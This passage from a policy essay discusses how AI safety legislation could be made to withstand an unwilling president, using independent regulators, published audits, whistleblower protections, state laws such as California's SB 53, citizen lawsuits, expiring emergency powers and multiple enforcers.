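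These procedures slow an agency down and can backfire. A president could fire so many commissioners that too few remain for a vote, leaving the agency unable to act. If the law lets companies release models unless the agency objects, they could then release anything, but if it requires the agency's approval, they couldn't release any new models. A law should therefore specify what happens when the agency does nothing, for example by allowing a model's release only if an outside evaluator has certified it.

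A regulator protected from the president can still be influenced by the industry. A commissioner with a secure 14-year term, for example, might hope for a job at an AI company afterward. North and Weingast thought that divided power helped with this problem in England, because anyone seeking a private favor after 1688 needed the approval of both king and Parliament and also faced independent courts. The American equivalent is to give several bodies a say, so that a company has to win over all of them.

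### Audits and whistleblowers

The public can still know what a published audit found even if a president later fires the auditor's boss. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and many have published nothing. To avoid this, an AI safety law would need to name the companies it covers or use a test they can't interpret for themselves.

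Some audit findings have to stay secret, because a detailed report on how a model helped with a weapon could teach readers to do the same. A reasonable compromise is to publish whether the company passed and what kind of problem the auditor found, and give the full report to the government. The auditor should decide which details to withhold from the public, since the company would be tempted to label embarrassing findings as security risks.

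Audits find only what auditors think to look for, and employees may know more. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays the person who gave it between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. Federal law also lets that person sue an employer who retaliates. These rules cover a company that lies to investors about its AI, but not necessarily one that is honest about taking a terrible risk.

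A whistleblower also needs someone to tell. If a president has decided that the safety fears are a hoax, officials who report to him may ignore the tip. An AI law could let employees go to a state attorney general or a congressional committee as well. Some tips would be mistaken or malicious, and companies would worry about their secrets, but a confidential channel reduces both problems with less harm than keeping employees silent.

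### State laws

A president can't repeal state laws such as SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because the largest AI companies operate in California, the law has effects far outside the state.

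Critics usually complain that companies face too many different rules. Evenett and colleagues report that 45 states considered nearly 700 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 113. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump added that a Colorado law on discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. Some state laws are bad, and a single good federal law would be simpler.

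The White House did not propose a federal replacement for state rules on frontier AI, though. Its March 2026 framework would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models while asking Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out. Industry standards would fill the gap, and companies can abandon those at any time. Congress could avoid the gap by overriding a state rule only when an equivalent federal one takes effect.

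### Courts

North and Weingast argued that independent judges were central to making the English government's promises believable. American federal judges serve for life, and Anthropic's case against the Pentagon showed that a judge can rule against a president's administration within months. But judges can enforce a promise only if someone has the right to sue over it. Executive orders normally include a clause stating that they create no right anyone can enforce in court, and Trump's January 2025 order on AI ends with one.

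Congress can let citizens sue to enforce a law. Under the Clean Air Act, citizens can sue polluters who break the emission limits, as well as the head of the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to do something the act requires. A similar clause in an AI law would let people sue if the government never ran the tests the law required.

The right to sue would be harder to use for AI. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury. A person who breathes smoke from a nearby smokestack has one, but a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe may not count. Courts are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Congress could help by letting parties with an obvious stake sue, such as a company that paid for tests its competitor skipped.

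### Emergency powers that expire

Emergency powers can easily become permanent. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents routinely do. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than four decades.

An expiry date works much better when someone else has to agree to the renewal. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which expanded the FBI's access to business records after the September 11 attacks, lapsed in March 2020 when Congress did not renew it. An AI law that let the president suspend a model could require a vote of Congress or a judge's approval to extend the suspension beyond 30 days. Some suspensions would end too early because Congress was busy with other disputes. That risk is worth taking, since the president could still ask a judge for an extension.

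### When a president won't enforce the law

None of these features makes a president who opposes a law enforce it energetically. In 2024, Congress passed a law that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. On January 20, the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban for 75 days. He extended the pause several times while looking for a buyer.

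Judges rarely order the government to bring a case, so a president can leave a law unenforced for a long time. But the TikTok law didn't disappear as Biden's order had. Companies that carried the app still had to worry that a later administration would fine them for it, and the owner gave up control of the American business a year later. Trump deserves part of the credit because he wanted a deal, but the law gave the owner a reason to accept one.

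An AI law will hold up better against neglect if it doesn't rely on one enforcer. State attorneys general could also have the power to enforce it, and companies could owe fines for each day they miss a deadline. The government could have long enough to collect those fines that the next administration could still do so. A company that ignored the law would then be counting on every future president, as well as the current one, not to enforce it. But an ambitious attorney general might bring weak cases for publicity, so the law should cap the penalties and let a federal court combine overlapping lawsuits.

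### Where a committed leader is still needed

A president can do more than anyone else to persuade his own party to pass the law. He also chooses the people who run the agencies. A testing office with a strict statute and an incompetent director would be worse, at least for a few years, than one with a brilliant director that relied on voluntary testing. Frazier notes that the government's testing center needs a lot more money and expert staff, and a president who cared could put both in his budget.

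Diplomacy depends on leaders even more. Only a president can make a deal with Xi Jinping, and a technology board like the one Carney proposed has little chance if the White House opposes it. Limits on a president can help him in these negotiations, because a foreign government has more reason to believe an American promise to test frontier models if a statute already requires the tests and the results are public.

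Trump could use the same method at home. If he intends to keep stopping dangerous AI projects, a law requiring the government to stop them would barely constrain him, and it would also bind his successors. Signing such a law would be better evidence of his intentions than another post, because a president who planned to let them continue would have a good reason to veto it.
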